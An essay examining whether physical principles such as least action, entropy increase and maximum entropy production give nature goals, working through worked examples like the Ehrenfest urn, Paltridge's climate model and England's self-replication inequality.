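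The principle of least action came back into favour around 1900, when it served as a formal unification of mechanics, electrodynamics, thermodynamics and relativity, according to *The Principle of Least Action as the Logical Empiricist's Shibboleth* (Stöltzner, 2002). Its leading advocate was Max Planck, the originator of quantum theory. In "Religion and Natural Science", a 1937 lecture according to the Vatican Observatory's *Religion and Natural Science*, he wrote that photons "behave like intelligent beings" because they always select the quickest curve to their goal. Science-Education-Research's *photons select the path which will take them most quickly* presents the passage as figurative language. Planck believed in God, but *Objective Laws as Stepping Stones to the Deity of Creation* describes his deity as identical with the power of natural law. He probably meant that nature has a rational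 order, not that photons want anything.

### Mirrors, end points and friction

If a lamp and an eye are at opposite ends of a half-circle mirror with a radius of 1 metre, light that bounces off the middle of the mirror travels 2.83 metres to the eye. A route that bounced 30° further round the curve would be only 2.73 metres long, so the real reflection takes longer than the nearby alternatives. Light also travels straight from the lamp to the eye, a distance of 2 metres, so it isn't limited to one best route.

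Jean d'Alembert and d'Arcy raised concave mirrors as a counterexample in the 1750s. In every case the travel time is stationary, meaning that a small change in the route makes no first-order difference to it. The action is also stationary and not always least. William Rowan Hamilton remarked in 1833 that the quantity nature supposedly economised was "often lavishly expended" (Butterfield 2004, *Between Laws and Models*). Veldman thinks that mirrors alone need not have settled the matter, because a defender could say that nature prefers a minimum wherever the set-up allows one. Such a preference would have exceptions, so it would not be a universal law of thrift.

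A more basic difficulty is that Fermat's principle does not by itself predict where light will go. It gives the path from a lamp to a coin under water, assuming that light from the lamp reaches the coin. The lamp also lights up countless other points, each with its own path of stationary time. To predict where a particular ray will go, one has to know its initial direction. The calculation for the ball likewise assumed that someone catches it after two seconds, whereas Newton's laws predict that time from a launch speed of 10 m/s.

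The two ends of the path are also mathematically interchangeable, since light travelling from the coin to the lamp follows the same route in reverse. Glick concludes that light has no target in the ordinary sense. He argues that if anything here is a goal, it is the stationary value itself, which is a feature of the whole journey rather than of a later state, and is not "best" in any obvious way.

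Friction is a separate problem, because the standard principle applies only to forces that can be derived from a potential energy, and friction cannot. Feynman replies that friction appears only because people leave out the motions of the particles involved, and that the fundamental laws do take the optimising form. This is a good defence of Tegmark's premise as a claim about fundamental physics. It helps less if someone wants to call rest the goal of a book that slides across a table and stops, because the standard principle covers the slide only if one also follows the molecules of the book and the table.

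Even where the principle works, it gives the same predictions as the ordinary equations of motion, so no experiment on the ball could favour a purposive description of its flight. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who put the principle at the centre of mechanics, saw it as a simple and general result of mechanical laws, not as a metaphysical principle. Butterfield points out that in the equivalent equations, the initial positions and velocities determine the path, so a causal interpretation is at least as good as one in terms of ends.

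### If the current changes

The lifeguard's route obeys the same equation as the ray, so obeying that equation can't make her action purposeful. *A Sharper Image* (2020) draws a similar parallel between the law of refraction and the match that Sommerhoff required between an action and its circumstances, since the ray's direction has to match the speeds of light in air and water. But Sommerhoff also required the match to hold in other possible circumstances, and the lifeguard and the light differ in that respect.

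Suppose a current of 1 m/s starts to flow along the shore towards her, while the swimmer clings to a buoy. If she still enters the water 18.1 metres along, the rescue takes 13.7 seconds. She could do it in 10.6 seconds by running about 25 metres along, five metres past the swimmer, and letting the current carry her back as she swims out. If a colleague shouts that the current has changed, she can alter course while she is still on the sand. If the colleague is wrong, she will alter course anyway and lose time. An article in Nautilus suggests that lifeguards rely on training and instinct, so she probably won't find the exact optimum, but she will change her route to reach the same person.

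Suppose someone aims a laser at an angle through the surface of a tank of water so that it hits a coin on the bottom, and then drains the tank. The beam continues straight and misses the coin. An ordinary lamp in the same place would still light the coin, but with light that left the lamp in a different direction, not with rays that turned in the air to make up for the missing water. Fermat's principle holds both before and after the tank is drained because it applies to whichever light arrives.

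### Whether the optimising form is deeper

A defender of Tegmark's premise can accept all this and still argue that the optimising form is more fundamental. Planck argued that relativity had overturned many theorems but not the principle of least action, because the action has the same value for all observers, however they move. Glick takes this argument seriously and suggests that the principle may be a constraint that any classical law of motion has to satisfy, as many philosophers regard the conservation of energy. If the principle were only a by-product of particular laws, its survival when those laws changed would be a puzzling coincidence.

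However, only the form of the principle carried over. If nature is economising, the quantity it economises depends on the theory. Feynman notes that in relativity the action is no longer based on kinetic energy minus potential energy, and that physicists have to find the right formula for each case by trial and error.

Quantum mechanics also explains why objects follow paths of stationary action. In Feynman's formulation, every possible path contributes to the probability that a particle arrives somewhere, and each contribution has a phase, like the angle of a clock hand. The phase is S/ħ, where S is the path's action and ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Contributions from neighbouring paths usually point in different directions and cancel. They add up only where the action is stationary, because neighbouring paths there have nearly the same phase. For the 1 kg ball, a flight's phase differs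 significantly from that of the real flight once its peak is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres higher or lower, less than a hundredth of the width of a proton, so the ball appears to follow a single path. This also explains why the action has to be stationary but not necessarily least.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem concludes that this explanation completely defeats the teleological interpretation. Glick disagrees, partly because the paths run through an abstract space of possible configurations, so their "interference" is not a physical mechanism like the interference of ripples on a pond. He thinks quantum theory hasn't shown the principle to be a mere by-product of ordinary causes, but he doesn't think this makes physics purposive.

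If Glick is right, some good explanations in physics do not explain later effects by earlier causes, and a law can restrict a whole history at once. That would support Tegmark's view that the optimising form is profound, but it would give little support to his claim about goals, because such a law would apply to everything equally. A missile whose seeker has been cut off from its fins obeys the same fundamental laws as a working one, so stationary action can't explain why only the working missile follows the aircraft.

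## Entropy increase as a goal

Entropy is a better candidate for a goal of nature than least action, because it has a direction. Light can follow the same path between the lamp and the coin either way, but milk that has spread through coffee does not separate again. Tegmark writes that the drink "appears to march irreversibly toward its own personal heat death goal". *The Cosmic Bellows*, a journal article, describes the whole universe as having lost its equilibrium in the Big Bang and "striving to regain it ever since". This language is easier to judge with a system simple enough that one can follow every molecule.

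### The Ehrenfest urn

The physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised such a system in 1907. *Marbles and Bottles-or Boxes illustrate Irreversibility and Recurrence* (2018) reports that the mathematician Mark Kac called it "one of the most instructive models in the whole of physics". In one version, 100 molecules, numbered 1 to 100, start in the left half of a box. At each step, someone draws one of these numbers at random and moves that molecule to the other half.

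The first draw has to move a molecule to the right, because there are none on the right to move back. Once there are 60 on the left, the next draw moves a molecule to the right with a probability of 60% and to the left with a probability of 40%. If n molecules are on the left, the expected change in n at the next step is

(1 − n/100) − n/100 = −(n − 50)/50.

On average, then, each step removes a fiftieth of the excess over 50. The expected number on the left after t steps is 50 + 50 × 0.98ᵗ, which is 56.6 after 100 steps and 50.9 after 200.

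An average over many boxes may not describe any single box. Baldovin, Caprini and Vulpiani (2019), in *Irreversibility and typicality*, remark that physicists need to explain why one hot pot cools, not how an imaginary collection of pots behaves. They simulated the urn with a thousand and with a million particles, starting with 90% on one side. Single runs stayed close to the average almost all the time, and proportionally closer with a million particles. They also proved that the probability that a run stays close to the average approaches one as the number of particles grows. With only 100 molecules, the scatter is noticeable: after 100 steps, a typical run is within about five molecules of the average of 56.6.

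The number on the left settles near 50 for the same reason that a shaken tray of ten coins usually shows about five heads. Only one arrangement has all the molecules on the left, while about 10²⁹ have 50 on each side, so the entropy rises from zero to about 66.8. About 96% of all arrangements have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left, so a process that moves at random among them spends nearly all its time in that range. No step aims at an even split, and when 60 molecules are on the left, four draws in ten make the split less even.

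Real molecules follow laws of motion rather than moving at random, but Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, explain why similar reasoning applies to them. The laws of classical mechanics never turn a set of detailed arrangements into a smaller set. If a rule of this kind moved the molecules in the urn, the 10²⁹ even-split arrangements would become 10²⁹ distinct arrangements after any given time. Fewer than 2 × 10¹³ arrangements have 90 or more molecules on the left, so at most about one in 5 × 10¹⁵ of the even splits could become that lopsided.

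The imbalance is far greater in a cup of coffee, which has roughly 10²⁵ molecules. Goldstein and colleagues therefore state the second law as a claim about most of the arrangements that fit a given macrostate. In these, entropy rises until the system reaches equilibrium, apart from rare, brief and shallow dips, and the system then stays in equilibrium for an extraordinarily long time.

### The best case for a goal

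The urn does well on the tests philosophers devised for goal-directedness. It is plastic, because it approaches an even split whether it starts with 100, 73 or no molecules on the left. It is also persistent. If someone moves 30 molecules back to the left once the split is even, the expected number there falls from 80 to 54 over the next 100 steps.

The urn's equation looks like a control loop's. An engineer who wanted to keep the number near 50 might build a machine that measured the excess and removed a fiftieth of it at each step. The machine would follow the same average course as the urn. The urn also passes Tegmark's test, for the same reason as the coffee.

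The machine has an internal gauge that could break and leave the excess uncorrected, but the urn has no gauge. With 80% of the molecules on the left, a draw picks one from the left 80% of the time because that is the share of molecules there. The urn therefore fails Nagel's independence condition, as the marble does.

The urn's persistence also depends on its size. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo objected to Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical explanation of the second law because a system left alone long enough will return almost exactly to its initial state. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) points out that an urn with three balls has all of them on the starting side about once every eight steps. Kac proved that the average number of steps between such returns is 2 to the power of the number of balls. For 100 balls this is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take nearly 3,000 times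 the age of the universe at a billion steps a second.

The urn therefore leaves its supposed goal, an even split, and returns all the way to where it started. Nothing holds it at an even split. It stays close to one for so long only because very few of its arrangements are very uneven.

### Hydrogen and oxygen without a spark

A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can sit in a flask at room temperature for years without reacting noticeably, although its entropy is far below the maximum. Forming 18 grams of water would raise the total entropy by about 800 joules per kelvin. The water would have less entropy than the gases, but the heat from the reaction would increase the entropy of the surroundings by more than this loss.

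The mixture doesn't react because the molecules would first have to loosen their existing bonds, and collisions at room temperature almost never provide enough energy. A spark provides enough, and the heat from the first reactions sets off the rest, but nothing in the flask looks for a spark. Similarly, if someone closes a door between the two halves of the urn, all 100 molecules will stay on the left until someone opens it.

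A chemist who wanted water from a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen would light it. *The ground of optimization*, an essay that tries to define optimisation as a physical process, makes a similar comparison. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere inside it, but a barrier on the slope will stop the ball. If the valley also contains an intelligent robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier.

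A missile can get stuck too. If an aircraft flies behind a hill, a simple heat-seeking missile loses its signal and doesn't search the other side. Similarly, a thermostat can't replace a broken heater. If getting stuck showed that a system had no goal, few things besides people and some animals would have goals. *The ground of optimization* describes a sequence of systems, from the ball alone to the ball with a clever robot, each able to cope with a wider range of disturbances than the last, and concludes that the difference is one of degree.

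This reply seems right about barriers. The missile can still reach its target despite gusts and turns, and the coffee can still reach equilibrium despite stirring and spilling, but some obstacles would stop either one. The flask does show that "entropy will reach its maximum" is often a poor prediction unless one also knows which routes to that maximum are open.

The essay also compares how easily one could give each system a different target. This too is a difference of degree, but a very large one. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot take a vase to another place, whereas a microscopic change generally won't make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. The missile is more like the robot, since reversing the connections to its fins would make it turn away from heat. Changing the coffee's target would require something like reversing the velocity of every molecule at once,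 which would in principle send the milk back to where it entered.

The second law also doesn't specify how fast entropy increases. With one draw per second, the urn gets close to an even split in a little over three minutes, and with one draw per year it takes two centuries. *On time's arrow in Ehrenfest models with reversible deterministic dynamics* studies a version of the urn that replaces random draws with a fixed, reversible rule. The time to reach equilibrium depends on the microscopic details, while the average time to leave it always grows exponentially with the size of the system.

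The second law does not set how fast entropy must increase, so a flask of chemicals that explodes today and one that sits unreacted for a century both obey it. By contrast, a missile's speed of response is part of what makes it a guided missile, because it has to correct its course faster than its target aircraft can change direction. Some physicists have proposed that physical systems also tend to produce entropy quickly, but that claim is not part of the second law.

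### The reversibility objection

In the 1870s, Josef Loschmidt raised another objection to Boltzmann's explanation. Newton's laws work equally well in reverse, so for every motion in which entropy rises there is a reversed motion in which it falls. As *Taming Entanglement* (2025) puts it, if statistics imply that entropy increases towards the future, they should also imply that it increases towards the past.

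Suppose someone looks into the urn after it has run for an immensely long time and finds 80 molecules on the left. The expected number 100 steps later is 54. But a long-running urn has the same statistics backwards as forwards, so the best estimate for 100 steps earlier is also 54. The 80 is most likely the peak of a rare fluctuation. The same reasoning about half-mixed coffee would suggest that the milk was more evenly spread a minute ago, when in fact someone had just poured it in.

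The usual answer is to assume that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. The philosopher David Albert named this assumption the "past hypothesis" in 2000. Statistical reasoning then applies forwards from that state, not backwards from the present. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) calls this the most widely accepted explanation of why entropy rises, but lists serious objections, including that the hypothesis looks ad hoc yet has implications as strong as those of a law of nature. *Time arrow without past hypothesis* (2023) offers a toy model that does without the hypothesis.

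If the usual answer is right, it is a problem for Tegmark's claim that the laws of physics have goals built in. The laws of motion in that explanation favour neither direction of time, and the direction comes from the initial state. A defender could reply that the initial state is itself a matter of law, and *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) argues that the past hypothesis is law-like. But such a law would describe how the universe began, not where it must end up. It would explain the lukewarm coffee by an earlier condition and the enormous number of ways to be lukewarm, whereas a teleological explanation is supposed to appeal to a later end state.

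But the objection applies to the missile as well as the coffee. A missile needs fuel, and the fuel's low entropy also traces back to the early universe. Anything that reliably does one thing and not its reverse seems to depend on the past in this way.

### Red and blue molecules

How much entropy rises also depends on which macrostates one chooses. Suppose 50 of the urn's molecules are red and start on the left, and the other 50 are blue and start on the right. An observer who can't see colour counts 50 on each side, so the entropy starts at its maximum of 66.8 and can't rise. For an observer who can see colour, only one arrangement fits the starting description, so the entropy starts at zero and rises to about 65 as the colours mix.

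The molecules and the draws are the same under both descriptions. If the urn's goal is maximum entropy, it has already achieved that goal under one description and is as far from it as possible under the other.

Goldstein and colleagues accept that physicists have some freedom in choosing macrostates, but they argue that the choice matters less as the number of particles grows. They also insist that, for a given choice of macrostates, entropy is an objective property of the system. They contrast this with the view that entropy measures an observer's ignorance, and cite a 2014 paper by Garibyan and Tegmark as one example of that view.

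They object with the example of a sealed room containing a battery-powered heater that has a 50% chance of being on. After ten minutes, the room's entropy is high if the heater was on and low if it was off. But the entropy of the observer's beliefs is somewhere between the two, so it is wrong in either case. They also ask whether heat flowed from cold things to hot ones before there were people to have beliefs about it.

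This is a good argument that mixing and cooling happen regardless of who is looking. It doesn't solve the problem of the red and blue molecules, because an observer who ignores colour isn't mistaken. *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?* (2014) adds that the distinction between useful work and useless heat reflects the aims of people in the age of steam engines. If so, some of the apparent purpose in the second law may come from the purposes of the people who formulated it.

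### Three bits that have to go somewhere

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that reaching a goal lowers the entropy of whatever the system steers, which is nearly the opposite of the connection Tegmark makes. In Samengo's examples, a self-driving car gets to the stadium's car park from anywhere in the city, and a team's passes bring the ball to the goal from anywhere on the pitch. In each case, many starting states lead to one or a few final states, so entropy falls.

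Suppose a missile is equally likely to start on any of eight headings and hits the aircraft from all of them. At the start, an observer needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information to specify the heading. At the end, the only possible outcome is a hit, so the uncertainty about the outcome is zero.

The underlying laws of physics are reversible, so eight different starting states of the world must lead to eight different final states. If the missile is in the same place in all eight, the differences must be somewhere else, such as the air that the fins disturbed or the heat of the motors that moved them. The three bits have left the system the observer was tracking.

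By the second law, entropy outside that boundary must rise by at least as much as it falls inside. Three bits correspond to about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and removing them at room temperature releases at least 9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A missile's engine releases millions of joules, so this minimum doesn't limit its designers in practice. But the second law is why something that keeps reaching goals needs a supply of order and a way to get rid of disorder. Samengo calls this metabolism in a broad sense. An animal, for example, takes in glucose and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat.

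Samengo's main illustration is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that operates a door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass only from right to left, so eventually all the gas is on the left. If there are 100 well-mixed molecules, each is equally likely to be on either side, so collecting them all on the left removes 100 bits of uncertainty. The demon has to store those bits in its memory, which it can't clear for reuse without giving off heat.

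An observer who ignores the demon could say that the gas "wants" to shrink, and would predict the gas quite well. If the observer includes the demon and its memory in the system, the entropy stays constant and the apparent goal disappears. Samengo adds that if the demon stops working on weekends, an observer who ignores it starts to make bad predictions.

The demon moves the urn in the opposite direction to the random draws. On Samengo's account, reaching a goal is a local fall in entropy made possible by a rise elsewhere. The missile slightly lowers the entropy of one variable and raises the entropy of its surroundings by much more. The rise that Tegmark calls nature's goal is more like a requirement for reaching goals.

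*The ground of optimization* gives a related reason to distinguish the two, since it requires the target states to be few compared with the possible starting states. A single hit meets this requirement, but the even split doesn't if one counts arrangements, because it covers 96% of them.

### Cooling coffee and shuffled cards

Samengo also claims the converse, that an observer can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls. This is much less plausible, because it would let an observer ascribe a goal to a cooling cup of coffee as readily as to the missile. When a 250-gram cup of coffee cools from 80 °C to 20 °C, its entropy falls by about 195 joules per kelvin, while the room's rises by about 214. The coffee would have reached room temperature from 70 °C or 90 °C too, so many starting states lead to one final state, and the information about where it started leaves as heat.

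Samengo accepts that almost any local fall in entropy can be treated as goal-directed, and says that observers ascribe goals only when doing so gives them an efficient way to predict what a system will do. But then the fall in entropy doesn't explain why people ascribe a goal to the missile and not to the cup.

Some goals may not require a fall in entropy. A casino's shuffling machine takes a new pack of cards in a known order and leaves it in any one of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, which raises the uncertainty about the order from zero to about 226 bits. The casino bought the machine to do this. One could answer that the machine steers a coarser variable, whether the pack is well shuffled. At that level many states do lead to one, because packs in many different conditions go in and well-shuffled packs come out.

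But the urn passes the same test. If the starting number on the left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, specifying it takes about 6.7 bits. After a few hundred steps, the number is usually between 40 and 60, and the uncertainty has fallen to about 4.4 bits. In a real gas, the missing information would pass into the detailed positions and velocities of the molecules, and Samengo explicitly allows information to escape into details too small to monitor. So anyone who counts the shuffling machine as goal-directed on these grounds must also count the milk in the coffee.

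## Maximum entropy production, dissipation-driven adaptation and causal entropic forces

Tegmark's third premise, that matter with an outside supply of energy organises itself to use the energy up, needs something stronger than the second law, and physicists have made several claims that might support it. The principle of maximum entropy production holds that systems with a steady supply of energy settle into the state that produces entropy fastest. Jeremy England proposes that a fluctuating energy source pushes matter into shapes that absorb its energy well, a process he calls dissipation-driven adaptation. Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer describe a "causal entropic force", which moves things towards positions from which many futures remain open.

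### Paltridge's climate model

Winds and ocean currents carry heat from the tropics towards the poles. In 1975 the atmospheric physicist Garth Paltridge tried to predict how much they carry without simulating any weather. He divided the Earth into zones and calculated the sunlight each zone absorbs and the heat it radiates. He treated the flow of heat between zones as unknown, and chose the flow that would produce entropy fastest.

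A version with only two zones shows why there is a fastest rate. Suppose the tropics absorb 300 watts per square metre, an equal area nearer the poles absorbs 180, and each zone radiates 2 watts per square metre more for every degree that it warms. If no heat flowed between them, the tropics would be 60 °C warmer. Each watt per square metre that flows narrows the gap by one degree. Heat that flows at a rate Q from a place at temperature T₁ to a colder place at T₂ produces entropy at the rate

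Q (1/T₂ − 1/T₁).

This rate is zero if no heat flows, and also if 60 watts per square metre flow, because the two temperatures are then equal. If the average temperature is 288 kelvins (15 °C), a flow of either 10 or 50 watts produces about 6 milliwatts per kelvin, and a flow of 30 watts produces the maximum, about 11. The rule therefore predicts that the tropics will be 30 degrees warmer.

Paltridge's own model was more detailed and, with very little physics, gave plausible temperatures and cloud cover. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, say that the model's temperatures approximately match measurements, and mention similar calculations for Mars and Saturn's moon Titan.

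However, the model maximises only part of the entropy that the Earth produces. Christopher Essex objected in 1984 that the absorption of sunlight at the ground produces more than ten times as much entropy as the winds and currents, so it is unclear why the smaller part should reach a maximum. *Extremal principle of entropy production in the climate system* reanalyses the model and finds that *minimising* the entropy from radiation also gives feasible climates. If opposite rules, applied to different parts of the total, both give a reasonable climate, the match with observation is weak evidence for either.

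Other researchers turned Paltridge's rule into a general principle. *Jaynes' MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* (2009) describes the principle as the claim that a flow system with many degrees of freedom and fixed flows or gradients tends towards the steady state that produces the most entropy, and places it outside present-day thermodynamics.

### The same currents as a minimum and a maximum

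Ilya Prigogine had earlier proved an apparently opposite result. Close to equilibrium, where flows are proportional to the forces that drive them, a system with some of those forces fixed settles into the steady state that produces the least entropy.

An electrical circuit shows how both principles can be right. Suppose 3 amps flow into two parallel wires, one with a resistance of 1 ohm and the other of 2 ohms. The current splits into 2 amps and 1 amp, and the wires give off 6 watts of heat. An even split would give off 6.75 watts, and sending all the current through the 1-ohm wire would give off 9. Of all the ways to split 3 amps, the real one produces the least heat and, at a given temperature, the least entropy.

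When the same wires are connected to a 2-volt battery, the real currents are still 2 amps and 1 amp. But they now give off the most heat, 6 watts, of all the currents for which the heat given off equals the power the battery supplies. An even split that meets this condition has 1.33 amps in each wire and gives off 5.33 watts, and using only the 1-ohm wire gives off 4 watts.

Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, discusses a maximum principle of this second kind and points out that it works only near equilibrium. *The maximum entropy production principle and linear irreversible processes* (2010) also treats the contradiction between the two principles as only apparent. Prigogine's theorem therefore doesn't refute maximum entropy production, but the theorem makes it hard to call either extreme the current's goal, because which one the current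 reaches depends on the alternatives the physicist compares it with.

Both principles can fail further from equilibrium. Ray and Boyd (2025), in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, studied systems that jump at random between states while an outside energy source drives some of the jumps, as in a laser. In their three-state example, the steady state generally didn't minimize entropy production and never maximized it. They then generated large random networks. When most of the states were directly connected to each other, entropy production usually came close to the minimum as the networks grew. It was further from the minimum in sparse networks.

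Ray and Boyd's maximum is an odd state. If the system could move into a state it never currently occupies, it would produce entropy at an unlimited rate in the first instant, which no steady state can match. A defender of maximum entropy production could fairly reply that the principle only compares steady states. But that leaves the principle without a general theorem to support it, and several people have tried to supply one.

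### Dewar's derivations

The best-known attempt is Dewar's *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*. Dewar counts *paths*, which are complete microscopic histories of the system over a period of time, whereas Boltzmann counted the microscopic arrangements that fit a macrostate. If p is the probability of a path, the entropy of the paths is −Σ p ln p.

Dewar first looks for the probabilities that make this entropy as large as possible while agreeing with what is known about the system, such as the flows across its boundary and the conservation of energy. In a steady state, this gives

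p ∝ exp(τσ / 2k_B),

where τ is the length of the period, σ is the path's average rate of entropy production and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A path that produces 2k_B more entropy than another over the whole period is therefore about 2.7 times as probable. He then lets the flows themselves vary within the remaining constraints, and argues that the most probable steady state is the one with the highest entropy production.

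Bruers objects that this last step assumes that more paths are available when the average entropy production is higher. The opposite is true in a simple model where flows between sites go forwards or backwards at random. A strong flow needs most of the steps to go the same way, and fewer paths do that, just as fewer arrangements of ten coins show ten heads than five. Near equilibrium, the logarithm of the number of paths in this model falls by τσ/2 (with σ in units of k_B). Bruers concludes that the argument leads to Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production.

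Dewar gave two more derivations in 2005. One relies on an approximation that holds only if a flow and its exact reverse are both close to the average, so the average flow must be small. This derivation therefore also works only near equilibrium, whereas Paltridge's followers wanted a principle for systems far from it. The other derivation concerns the total entropy production, whereas Paltridge's rule maximises the entropy that one unknown flow produces. In Bruers's model, maximising the entropy from that one flow gives a definite value for how easily heat or matter flows there, while maximising the total makes that value infinite. Even a sound proof about the total would therefore not cover Paltridge's rule.

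*The second law, maximum entropy production and Liouville's theorem* (2011) cites a 2009 paper by Dewar whose title calls maximum entropy production "an inference algorithm" and adds "don't shoot the messenger". Dewar had already put forward this idea in his earlier paper, where he wrote that a wrong prediction is informative because it reveals a constraint that someone had left out. This is a reasonable way to make predictions from incomplete information, but it gives up the claim that matters to Tegmark. On this reading, the scientist maximises something, rather than the physical system, and a failed prediction can't count against the principle.

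### Convection cells and silver chains

Convection is the standard laboratory example. If someone heats a thin layer of liquid gently from below, heat moves up by conduction while the liquid stays still. Above a critical temperature difference between bottom and top, the liquid starts to circulate in regular rolls called Bénard cells. Suppose the bottom is at 30 °C, the top is at 20 °C and conduction alone would carry 100 watts per square metre. If the rolls carry 300 watts per square metre, entropy production triples, from about 11 to 34 milliwatts per kelvin per square metre.

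Bruers describes the hypothesis behind this example as a selection rule, under which the most stable of several possible steady states is the one that produces the most entropy. He knew of no proof and doubted that it was generally true. Buoyancy explains the rolls more directly. Warm liquid at the bottom is lighter than the liquid above it, and its buoyancy overcomes the drag of viscosity only when the temperature difference exceeds the critical value. This explains why the rolls don't appear below that value, even though they would carry more heat there too if someone stirred the liquid to create them.

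*On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions* (2014) gives a counterexample to the maximum entropy production principle, using an equation that describes waves and patterns. It also argues that many of the supporting cases, including the atmosphere and growing crystals, concern only the entropy that crosses the system's boundary.

Han and colleagues think the principle has lacked precise experiments, so they ran one. They filled glass vials with about 10 millilitres of alcohol containing silver nanowires or flakes, and applied a high voltage between two steel needles 6 millimetres apart. With enough voltage, the particles linked up into a conducting bundle between the needles. The bundle turned electrical energy into heat, so its entropy production was easy to measure as current times voltage divided by temperature. When they connected two vials in parallel, usually only one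 developed a bundle, and the other produced almost no entropy. The entropy production of the vials and the supply circuit together ended up close to the calculated maximum. They conclude that only the path with the highest entropy production survives, and suggest that natural selection may be a special case of this.

But they themselves explain the competition with ordinary circuit theory. Suppose a 100-volt source feeds two parallel vials, each with a resistance of 100 million ohms, through a 1-million-ohm resistor. At first, both vials receive about 98 volts. Once a bundle lowers one vial's resistance to 10,000 ohms, nearly all the voltage drops across the resistor, and both vials receive about 1 volt. That is presumably too little to build a second bundle.

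The result also depends on whether one counts the entropy produced by the bundle or by the whole circuit. The bundle gives off the most heat, 2.5 milliwatts, when its resistance equals the resistor's 1 million ohms. The whole circuit then gives off 5 milliwatts, half its maximum of 10. By the time the bundle's resistance has fallen to 10,000 ohms, the circuit gives off 9.9 milliwatts, but the bundle gives off only 0.1. Han and colleagues report this shift of heat from the vial to the supply circuit, and say that any principle of maximum entropy production has to specify which entropy it means. If the bundle had a goal, it would be an odd one, because the bundle moves past the point where it gives off the most heat, and most of the entropy ends up coming from the resistor outside it.

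A power supply that held the current constant might distinguish the proposed law from rival explanations. A better conductor would then give off *less* heat, since heat at constant current is proportional to resistance. If bundles still formed, it would be because an electric field makes silver particles attract each other, regardless of the effect on entropy production. Han and colleagues acknowledge that maximum entropy production is still heavily debated and not widely accepted.

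### Life as a way of using up gradients

In the 1990s Eric Schneider and James Kay extended the idea to living things. A gradient is a difference, such as in temperature or pressure, that can drive a flow. They argued that organisms and ecosystems exist as further ways to break down the gradient that sunlight creates on Earth. Ray and Boyd open their paper with Schneider's slogan, "Nature abhors a gradient."

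Similar proposals continue to appear. Moroz and Chong (2026), in *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems*, describe cells, multicellular organisms and societies as successive steps in energy dissipation, each opening up new energy sources. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics* (2025) holds that the birth and early evolution of life should obey this principle as long as the conditions for it persist.

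Life does seem to have found more and more energy to use. But Alfred Lotka had attributed this to competition, an explanation Han and colleagues also discuss. Where energy is available, natural selection favours organisms that capture more of it, and those organisms usually dissipate more. Lotka's account makes dissipation a by-product of survival, whereas Schneider and Kay's makes survival a means to dissipation. Both accounts predict the same broad trend, so the trend isn't evidence for one over the other.

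Where the accounts differ, the evidence seems to favour Lotka's. A forest keeps energy in its wood for centuries, although a fire could release it in an afternoon. Bears store fat, and seeds can stay dormant for years. Saving energy makes sense if it helps organisms survive and reproduce, but it is hard to reconcile with a principle of fastest dissipation.

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, criticize Rod Swenson's "law of maximum entropy production", which holds that a system takes whichever available path uses up gradients fastest, given its constraints. Swenson also stresses that the physicist Rudolf Clausius wrote that the universe "strives" (*strebt*) to increase its entropy. Froese and colleagues answer that an organism that dissipated its energy as fast as possible would soon reach equilibrium with its surroundings and die. Swenson grants that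 living things dissipate energy more slowly than they could, and explains that this lets them reach more distant supplies of energy. But if the law acts only on the gradients present here and now, the extra dissipation that a slower path would bring next year can't explain why a system takes that path today.

They add their own test, the "participation criterion", which requires that measurement could in principle distinguish behaviour directed at an end from behaviour that isn't. Swenson's law fails this test by construction because it gives every dissipating structure the same end. Under the law, a Bénard cell and a bacterium are equally goal-directed.

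The criterion also requires that the measurable difference not already have a complete physical explanation. A missile fails this requirement because its seeker and fins fully explain its steering. Froese and colleagues hope to meet it by supposing that purposes show up as extra unpredictability in an organism's workings, an idea they call speculative. Their objection to Swenson needs only a weaker test, that ascribing a goal should distinguish some systems from others. That test is already a problem for a goal that everything with an energy supply has.

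### England's inequality

England's work starts from a more secure result. Under the microscopic laws, for a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, a microscopic change that releases heat Q is exp(Q/k_BT) times as probable as its exact reverse. A change that releases 10 k_BT of heat is thus about 22,000 times as probable as its reverse.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied this to anything that copies itself. The version that he published in 2013 can be written as

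⟨Q⟩/k_BT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ).

- ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat that one act of copying releases into the surroundings. Dividing it by k_BT turns it into the entropy gained there.
- ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system, which includes the organism, its food and its waste (in units of k_B).
- g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies.
- δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the materials that it came from.

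The left side is the total entropy that one act of copying produces, and the right side measures how irreversible the copying is. Faster copying and more durable copies both raise this minimum. England estimated that an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction releases roughly 10. DNA is much more durable, so its minimum would be 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the same reaction could supply. England found this intriguing because other researchers had argued on different grounds that RNA copied itself before DNA did.

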